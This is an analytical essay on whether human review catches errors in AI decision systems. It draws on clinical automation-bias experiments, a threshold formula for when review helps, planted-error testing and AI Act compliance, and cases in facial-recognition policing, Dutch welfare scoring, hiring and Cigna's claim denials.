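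A fallible second reviewer can still be useful, but only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose the software makes 20 errors and the first overseer catches 60 per cent, leaving eight. If the second reviewer also catches 60 per cent of the remainder, together they find about 17 of the 20. If the same display misleads both, and the second catches only 20 per cent of the remainder, they find between 13 and 14. In the staffing example, that smaller gain would require five overseers instead of 2.5, and the second reviewer would also add false overrides.

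In its checklist, the EDPS asks for independent review by more than one person where a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and for a fixed way to settle disagreements. If two reviewers in triage assign different priorities, the patient could keep the higher one until a doctor decides. But more reviewers will not help if they all share the same wrong aim. The EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. If a hospital judges nurses by how fast the queue moves, they may likewise agree with one another and overlook the same patient.

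Laux's principles of justification and transparency therefore deserve priority over adding a second reviewer for every case. They apply to the hospital's targets as well as to its staff, and they cost less. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, and re-checking that share of the 400 alerts takes two hours per shift. The re-check usually comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can show whether the first overseer catches errors at all. The hospital needs to know this before it pays for a second overseer.

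## Testing whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Before a hospital tests its own overseers, it helps to know how clinicians elsewhere have performed. Researchers have given doctors AI advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they followed the wrong advice. Doctors followed some of it in every experiment, but the rate varied greatly with the task, the doctors' experience and what they saw on the screen.

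### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians who took part should have been well prepared, because they had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

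Doctors who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group found the right diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these successes probably came from doctors who never looked at the flawed advice.

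The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the advice did more good than harm overall. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the course helped somewhat. But these doctors still missed some of ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of training, which is more than most hospitals are likely to give.

The 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS cites, found a much larger effect. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The AI's suggestion was always right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was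 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

The experiment used no real AI. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but these were wrong far more often than those of a tool that a hospital would buy. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, also points out that a BI-RADS category is not yet a diagnosis. The study shows how badly experts can err when they trust a system, but its percentages do not apply to a working clinic.

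Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and less alarming. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had none. They did barely better than chance, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. However, the researchers looked for copying in general, so their result does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake.

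### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In the most informative experiment for oversight, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, on 200 MRI scans of the knee. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order.

With AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. The researchers counted 132 of these errors (45.5 per cent) as automation bias, meaning that the clinician had been right without the AI but was wrong when the AI was wrong.

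The AI misled a clinician in 1.7 per cent of readings and corrected a clinician's mistake in 10.4 per cent. Automation bias caused 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors. That share is high because the AI had removed so many of the other errors.

People do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the 132 errors might have happened anyway. As a rough check, the study's figures show that clinicians who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in about one in four readings when the AI was wrong, but in fewer than one in 200 when it was right. The scans the AI misread were probably harder, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

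As precautions, the researchers showed the AI's confidence next to each diagnosis, gave examples of wrong diagnoses, and told participants not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Even so, the AI misled clinicians most often when its confidence was low. In interviews with 20 of the participants, all denied that it had misled them. A hospital therefore cannot rely on staff reports to detect automation bias.

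The test was artificial, since nobody normally reads 200 scans for a single injury, and the clinicians could not examine the patients. Some researchers also had a commercial interest, as two worked for a medical AI company and three held a patent on the software. But the double reading lets readers calculate how well the clinicians oversaw the AI, which few studies allow.

### Whether explanations help

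Doctors might catch the software's error if they could see that it reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, participants reviewed nine written cases of hospital patients. Some received advice from a systematically biased AI model. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the biased model made their diagnoses less accurate and that image-based explanations did not reduce the harm.

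A later study compared local and global explanations of AI advice. A local explanation concerns the image at hand, for example by marking the area the AI flagged as suspicious. A global explanation describes more generally how the AI reaches its conclusions. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that when the AI was right, doctors were right in 92.8 per cent of cases with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When the AI was wrong, doctors were right in only 23.6 per cent of cases with local explanations and 26.1 per cent with global ones.

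Local explanations thus made good advice more convincing but did not help clinicians spot bad advice. They would still raise overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in at least three cases out of four, because they added 7.5 points when it was right and subtracted 2.5 when it was wrong. A hospital may therefore have good reason to buy software that marks suspicious areas, but it should not count the marks as a safeguard against the software's errors.

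Much less is known about the effect of the fluent explanations that language models give. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, observes that earlier research mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

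### Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion

Asking overseers to form their own view before seeing the system's answer is a common recommendation, but there is little evidence that it works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which mapped the review literature in October 2026, found that reviews generally recommend remedies for bias without gathering evidence on whether they work. It does mention an experiment on "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept an answer, such as asking them for their own answer first.

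The knee experiment did not test whether clinicians do better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but its results illustrate the possible trade-off. The AI misled clinicians 132 times and corrected them 833 times. If committing first had halved the number of harmful changes, it would have prevented 66 errors. But people who have committed to a wrong answer may also defend it, and rejecting just 8 per cent of the 833 useful corrections would have cancelled the benefit. A trial of this remedy therefore has to count both effects, and so should a hospital that introduces it.

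Another approach is to hide the AI's answer in the cases where it is most likely to mislead. In the knee study, researchers combined existing answers to simulate hiding the software's diagnosis from clinicians for the 16 riskiest scans. Misleading events would have fallen by 41.7 per cent and useful corrections by only 3.2 per cent. Total errors would have fallen modestly, from 290 to 265. However, the researchers chose the 16 scans after seeing how the clinicians had done on them.

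*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from January 2026, suggests that withholding poor predictions helps more when the human is better than the AI, and that showing every prediction is preferable when the AI is better. Withholding predictions is therefore likely to become less useful as systems improve.

### Skill after exposure to AI

An overseer who uses AI every day may gradually lose the skill to notice its errors. The best evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

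Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

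The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Budzyń and colleagues also do not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

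Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same loss in a larger prospective trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

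| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. From the period before AI use to the period after it, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. It would still matter in a hospital, because the overseers there keep using the system, as the Polish doctors did. They work with it almost every day and need their own judgement when it fails.

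The Norwegian result also does not rule out a smaller loss, especially among the inexperienced doctors, some of whom performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Other findings are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could mask some loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study followed only six doctors.

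To find out whether its staff are losing skill, a hospital needs to measure their performance before it introduces the system. Without that baseline, it cannot recognise a decline later. Once the system is in regular use, the hospital should repeat the measurement on days when staff work without AI.

### When doctor and AI together beat either alone

Wilson and colleagues report that the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs tend to show performance losses when they make decisions, but gains when they create something. A doctor is therefore more likely to benefit from AI when drafting a letter with it than when checking its diagnoses. Wilson and colleagues also conclude from the survey that a better model can lead to a worse joint result.

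Newer work is partly consistent with this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study from September 2026, cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests larger benefits when doctors receive training or the workflow requires them to collaborate with the AI. Most of these trials used written cases, and results may differ in live consultations.

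The knee experiment is an exception to the survey's pattern, because the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone, even though the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Based on the experiment's published breakdown, the AI alone was right in about 91 per cent of readings. The general orthopaedic clinicians were right in 79 per cent alone and 95.5 per cent with the AI.

This was possible because the clinicians and the AI mostly misread different scans. When the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone would have been right about three times in four on average. The Microsoft diagnosis study did not determine how far the clinicians' and the AI's errors overlapped.

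Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In another experiment, radiologists did not improve on average when they received AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own assessment as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Their performance did improve when they received information about the patient that the AI lacked. The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI or a human rather than to both.

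That advice may raise average accuracy, but it would leave many patients with no human who could intervene. A hospital should follow it only for acts where errors are minor or easy to undo. For other acts, it needs to test whether its own review step does more good than harm.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Three numbers decide whether a review step reduces errors: the AI's error rate (e), the overseer's detection rate (h) and the false override rate (f). The overseer corrects errors in a share eh of all cases and adds new ones in a share (1 − e)f. Review lowers the number of errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. Solving this for e gives

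e > f / (h + f)

If an overseer catches 60 per cent of errors (h = 0.6) and wrongly changes 1 per cent of correct outputs (f = 0.01), the threshold is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6 per cent. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 cases at values below and above this threshold.

| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 120 | 30 |
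| Errors the overseer adds | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 178 | about 120 |

The same careful overseer reduces the first system's error rate but more than doubles the second's. The second system is more accurate, so the overseer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct output to a wrong one.

The experiments let us calculate this threshold for real doctors. In the table below, a wrong answer after correct advice counts as a false override.

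| Task | Detection rate | False override rate | Review lowers errors if the AI is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 67% | 0.7% | 1% of cases |
| Images with local explanations | 24% | 7% | 23% |
| Images with global explanations | 26% | 15% | 36% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 20% | 51% |

The knee clinicians were excellent overseers, and their AI was wrong in 9 per cent of readings, far above their threshold. The inexperienced mammogram readers would have improved only a system that was wrong more often than right. These figures come from small and artificial experiments, so a hospital should not adopt any of them as its own. The range from 1 to 51 per cent is a reason to test, because nobody could guess where a particular department lies within it.

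The formula counts all errors equally, but weighting them by severity can reverse the result. In the example with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the overseer corrects 30 errors and adds about 100. Review still reduces total harm if each of the 30 would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each of the 100. This is quite likely in triage, where missing a heart attack does far more harm than moving someone up the queue needlessly.

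Review can also harm patients overall if the errors it adds are more serious than those it corrects. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the overseer corrects 120 errors and adds 98. Patients are worse off if the 98 are mostly urgent alerts that a tired nurse has dismissed and the 120 are mostly harmless cases that the software ranked too high. A hospital should measure detection and false override rates separately for dangerous and minor errors, because a single overall rate may hide that overseers catch the easy errors and miss the deadly ones.

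### Tests with planted errors

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians catch the AI's errors more quickly by planting errors than by waiting for natural ones, because it knows in advance where the planted errors are. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, collecting 50 natural errors takes about 2,500 cases, and someone would have to establish the right answer in every one, including those where the clinician and the software agreed.

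The test could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past cases in which the right answer is known.
2. Change the system's output in some of them to a plausible wrong answer, and leave the rest correct.
3. Present the cases to overseers on their usual screen, at their usual pace.
4. Record which errors they correct, how quickly, and which correct outputs they change.

The test should include false alarms as well as missed dangers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used 20 brain scans, and the AI had made at least one false finding in half of them. Nine radiologists read the scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Such a comparison shows whether an overseer missed something because of the AI or would have missed it anyway.

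Suppose overseers catch 45 of 50 planted errors. The measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95% interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent, because chance plays a large part with so few cases. A hospital that requires 90 per cent cannot yet tell whether its overseers meet that standard. If they caught 450 of 500, the interval would narrow to between 87 and 92.5 per cent. Even catching 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93 per cent.

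The total can also hide differences between people. If five nurses each face ten planted errors, 45 catches may mean that each nurse missed one or that one nurse missed five. In the second case, that nurse caught only half the errors, compared with an average of 90%, so patients on that nurse's shift have much weaker protection.

Measuring the false override rate takes many more cases, because the rate is usually low. If overseers change none of 50 correct outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, which would badly degrade an accurate system's results. A hospital could mix the 50 errors with 2,450 correct outputs, for a realistic error rate of 2 per cent. The realistic rate matters because people who see an error in every second case soon become more watchful than they would be at work. If the overseers wrongly changed 25 of the 2,450 correct outputs, the interval for the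 false override rate would run from about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent.

With these results, review would reduce the number of errors even on the most pessimistic reading, since the threshold would then be 1.9 per cent. But at three minutes per case, the test would take 125 hours of staff time. A smaller department could add a few test cases to each week's work and combine the results over a year, as long as the software and the way of working stay the same.

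### Planting errors in live care

A weakness of tests on past cases is that overseers know they are being tested. To find out how they perform at three in the morning, a department may be tempted to plant errors in live care. The Spanish and European authorities disagree on whether this is ever acceptable, and the answer should depend on what the hospital plants.

Testing clinicians by planting errors in the system's output for a real patient is indefensible. If the clinician misses the error, the hospital has deliberately exposed the patient to harm, without consent, to learn something about its staff. A second person could stand by to correct the error, but they may also be distracted and miss it, which is the kind of lapse the test is meant to detect.

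Adding a fictional patient or an old scan to the live queue raises less serious objections, as long as it cannot affect a real patient's place. At three minutes each, 50 test cases take two and a half hours away from real patients. A hospital should avoid testing at its busiest times, even though it would learn the most then. It also needs a legal basis for using old records, unless it removes everything that could identify the patient.

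The hospital also briefly deceives the overseers. It can reduce the deception by telling them beforehand that test cases will appear, without saying when, and by revealing each one as soon as the overseer has dealt with it. It should not use the results for discipline, for the same reason that it should not punish overrides. Even in a fair scheme, a nurse who sees an absurdly low priority may assume that it is another test and take her time with a real patient. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat every case as real until the screen identifies it as a test.

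Refusing all live tests also has a drawback, because patients then depend on a safeguard that nobody has checked under working conditions. A hospital could reasonably begin with past cases in a copy of the system, and move to fictional cases in live work only if the first results leave an important question open. An ethics committee should approve the live tests, and the hospital should stop them immediately if a test case affects a real patient.

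### Testing for legal compliance

A good test result alone does not show that a hospital complies with the AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that the overseer has received adequate training and a warning about automation bias. In an empirical test, the auditor observes whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs.

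Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but the experiments show that they can prove little about whether clinicians will catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training and the knee clinicians had received an explicit warning, so both groups would have passed a checklist, yet they still followed wrong advice.

Empirical tests measure whether clinicians catch the system's errors, but they cost much more. They require people who can design and interpret such studies, and Langer and colleagues point out that results from one setting may not apply in another. An auditor cannot use a detection rate for knee scans to judge how well clinicians catch errors in triage. It is also unclear how often a hospital would have to repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff can invalidate the old result. Small organisations may decide not to use AI because they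 cannot afford to test whether they comply.

Nobody has defined what counts as effective oversight. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so an auditor who learns that overseers caught 45 of 50 errors cannot tell whether that is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a deployer could afterwards defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The draft European standard on oversight may eventually help.

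Some risks have no agreed right answer to test against. An auditor can plant a wrong diagnosis, but people disagree about what makes a ranking fair, and the definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. Recruiters who put their employer's interests before fairness might pass every test for factual errors.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That condition seems too weak, because an ineffective arrangement can meet every item on the checklist and so never be tested. It would be better to base the choice on the possible harm, so that a triage system always needs an empirical test while an appointment scheduler needs only the checklist.

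Until a standard exists, a hospital can at least guard against judging its own results too leniently. Before the test, it can write down which errors count as dangerous, what share of them overseers must catch, how many false overrides it will accept, and what it will do if overseers fall short. If they fall short with the triage terminal, for example, the hospital might bar the software from moving anyone down the list until a new test succeeds.

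## Judging human review in policing, welfare, hiring and insurance

A hospital can test its overseers before it relies on them. Someone who inspects a police force, a benefits office, an employer or an insurer usually arrives later, when reviewers have already handled thousands of cases, and has to judge the review from records and interviews. Four questions cover most of what the inspector needs to know:

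1. Did a human see the case before the decision took effect? Compare the times of the machine's output, the human's decision and the first effect on the person.
2. What information did the human have? Ask to see the reviewer's actual screen, and find out what else the reviewer could look up.
3. How long did the human spend? Divide the hours that reviewers worked by the number of cases.
4. How often did the human depart from the machine? Count changes in the person's favour and against it separately.

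Courts have raised similar questions. The Amsterdam judges, for example, asked what Uber's staff had assessed. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A reviewer who has ten minutes per case but sees only the machine's conclusion can check it no better than one who has the whole file but only two seconds.

### Policing: two pictures and a decision to stop

In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If two faces are similar enough, the software sends both pictures to officers, who decide whether to stop the person, so in principle an officer reviews every match before anyone is stopped.

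Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials in London for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could analyse 42 matches. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and decided to stop the people identified in the other 26, but four of them disappeared in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that officers had stopped the right person eight times and the wrong person 14 times.

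These figures allow a rough estimate of the control room's detection rate. Even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers there caught only 16 of at least 30 errors, or at most 53 per cent. They rejected more than a third of the matches, but 14 wrongly matched people still had to prove their identity in the street. Fussey and Murray also saw a "presumption to intervene", with some officers on the street acting before the control room had decided.

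The technology has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists 203 deployments, more than three million scanned faces, 2,077 alerts and ten false alerts. The force calculates its false alert rate, 0.0003 per cent, as a share of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that were false, about 0.5 per cent, is more useful for judging human review because officers see only the alerts. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to show whether the software is biased, but they are a good reason to record errors by group.

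An officer who has seen 200 correct alerts may find it hard to doubt the next one. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime. By his account, officers held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport. The check before the stop had failed to catch the error, and the officers were slow to accept evidence that the software was wrong.

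British judges have also ruled that the officer's check does not make up for biased software. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal called the check an important safeguard but held that the force still had to investigate whether the software discriminated by race or sex, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

#### What a second verifier adds

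The AI Act's two-person rule will require a second check of such matches, though with wide exceptions for the police. As in triage, a second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. The false matches that fool the first verifier are probably the closest lookalikes, so a second person looking at the same two pictures is likely to accept most of them, especially if they can see that the first verifier said yes.

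The second verifier helps much more with different information, such as another photograph, the wanted person's height or a tattoo. In the Essex study, officers found the 14 errors because they could ask people who they were. The officers had already stopped these people, so the identity check came before a possible arrest but too late to prevent the stop. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses police officers who review AI analyses of air passengers, and lists over-reliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge as reasons they may fail. A second officer solves none of these problems if both officers have the same few seconds, see the same screen and lack the same knowledge.

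Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a court or an independent authority must authorise the use beforehand, although in urgent cases the police may begin at once if they apply for authorisation within 24 hours. Frankfurt's police started using the technology around the main railway station in July 2025. A judge examines the reason for a search but cannot know whom the software will misidentify, so officers still have to check each match.

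Published error figures from the EU are scarcer than British ones. Germany's Federal Police reported a false alert rate below 0.1 per cent in its test at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. Even a rate that low could produce up to 100 false alerts for every 100,000 passers-by.

### Welfare: a risk score without reasons

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a model that the tax authority used from 2013 to give benefit applications a risk score. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why an application had scored highly.

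An official could read the application and ask the parents for documents, but saw only that the system had rated the family a risk. The official could not tell whether the score came from a suspicious entry, a low income or a foreign passport. That is a poor basis for correcting the system, and it encourages officials to look for fraud.

Officials also had little room to be lenient once they found a problem. Under the tax authority's interpretation of the law, a family could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The software was only one cause of the scandal, because other families came under suspicion when investigators targeted whole childcare agencies. Better information about the scores would have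 helped some parents, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule.

Parents could object and go to court throughout, but this later review failed for years because the judges applied the same strict rule as the officials. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. By then many had spent years in debt and under suspicion of fraud, which compensation could not undo, and some had lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care since 2015, but the count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

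SyRI (System Risk Indication), another Dutch system, allowed authorities to combine data such as work, benefits, tax and housing records to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Staff at an inspectorate examined the software's results before passing on a risk report, and the report alone did not lead to a penalty. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that such a report still had a significant effect on a person's private life.

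The court found that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people that it had reported them. The court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. The judgment suggests a strict approach to the second question. If an authority will not reveal what its software and reviewers worked with, an inspector cannot verify that the review protects anyone and should not assume that it does.

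### Hiring: professionals who disagreed with the AI and still discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step experiment.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which served as a measure of job performance. They also received a loan in a game and decided how much to pay back. Next, the researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality.

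In the last step, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 decided alone, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

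These conditions favoured oversight. The professionals saw every case before deciding, knew what the AI had taken into account, had an explicit warning and were free to disagree. They often did. Even when the grades differed clearly, they chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

This disagreement did not remove the discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who received its advice discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. Professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and their own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so some of the overrides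 replaced the AI's bias with the reviewer's.

The experiment greatly simplified hiring. Nobody could read a full CV or talk to an applicant, and the payments were only a few euros. The payment rule may also have discouraged fairness, since most professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time. Many real recruiters have a similar incentive, because their employers judge them by how well their hires perform.

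Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They were willing to let AI analyse data but trusted it less to guide decisions, and least of all to judge "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They believed they were better than AI at assessing individual cases. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

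*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving reviewers such guidance, letting them justify overrides, showing them data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring outcomes. Experience with the system may not be enough. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

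A University of Washington study found a similar effect when it asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the participants' choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate.

#### When the recruiter cannot see inside the model

Newer recruitment software uses large language models, which makes the inspector's second question harder to answer. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements for providers into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. One question on Article 14 is what information and tools help the overseer interpret the system's output. Recruiters should be able to find out why an applicant received a particular score, so that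 they can notice errors or biased reasoning and override the recommendation if necessary.

The provider of the recruitment software may be unable to supply that explanation if it has built its product on another company's closed model. The AI Act entitles the provider to fairly general documentation from the model's developer, but the more detailed file goes only to the authorities. The EU's code of practice for such models is voluntary and largely keeps to the same limits. A contract can secure some of the missing information, but Punzi and colleagues point out that the developers of large models have much more bargaining power than their customers. The employer may then have a score and a plausible explanation but no way to check whether the explanation is true.

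The order of steps creates another problem. In the process that Punzi and colleagues describe, the software compares CVs with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist before a recruiter makes the final decision. If the recruiter opens only the shortlist, nobody has looked at the other applicants. An inspector should therefore ask the first question about a rejected applicant. The toolkit still needs practical testing, and good answers to 488 questions about a system's design would not prove that recruiters correct its errors.

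### Insurance: 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, reviewed claims. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment. Claims that did not match went to a Cigna doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

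That makes 100 hours for all the denials together. At three minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 cases at once. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files. Each month the company gave its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

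On these figures, a doctor acted before each denial took effect but had neither the information nor the time to judge it. The harm was mostly financial because, as Cigna pointed out, the reviews took place after the treatment and so did not stop anyone from receiving it. But a bill can deter a patient from having the next test, and a wrong denial can be reversed only if someone contests it. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

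Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had found the deficiency his own doctor suspected, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and described it as a process for common, low-cost tests and treatments. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it disputed the figure of 1.2 seconds. Cigna said that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the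 company's coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

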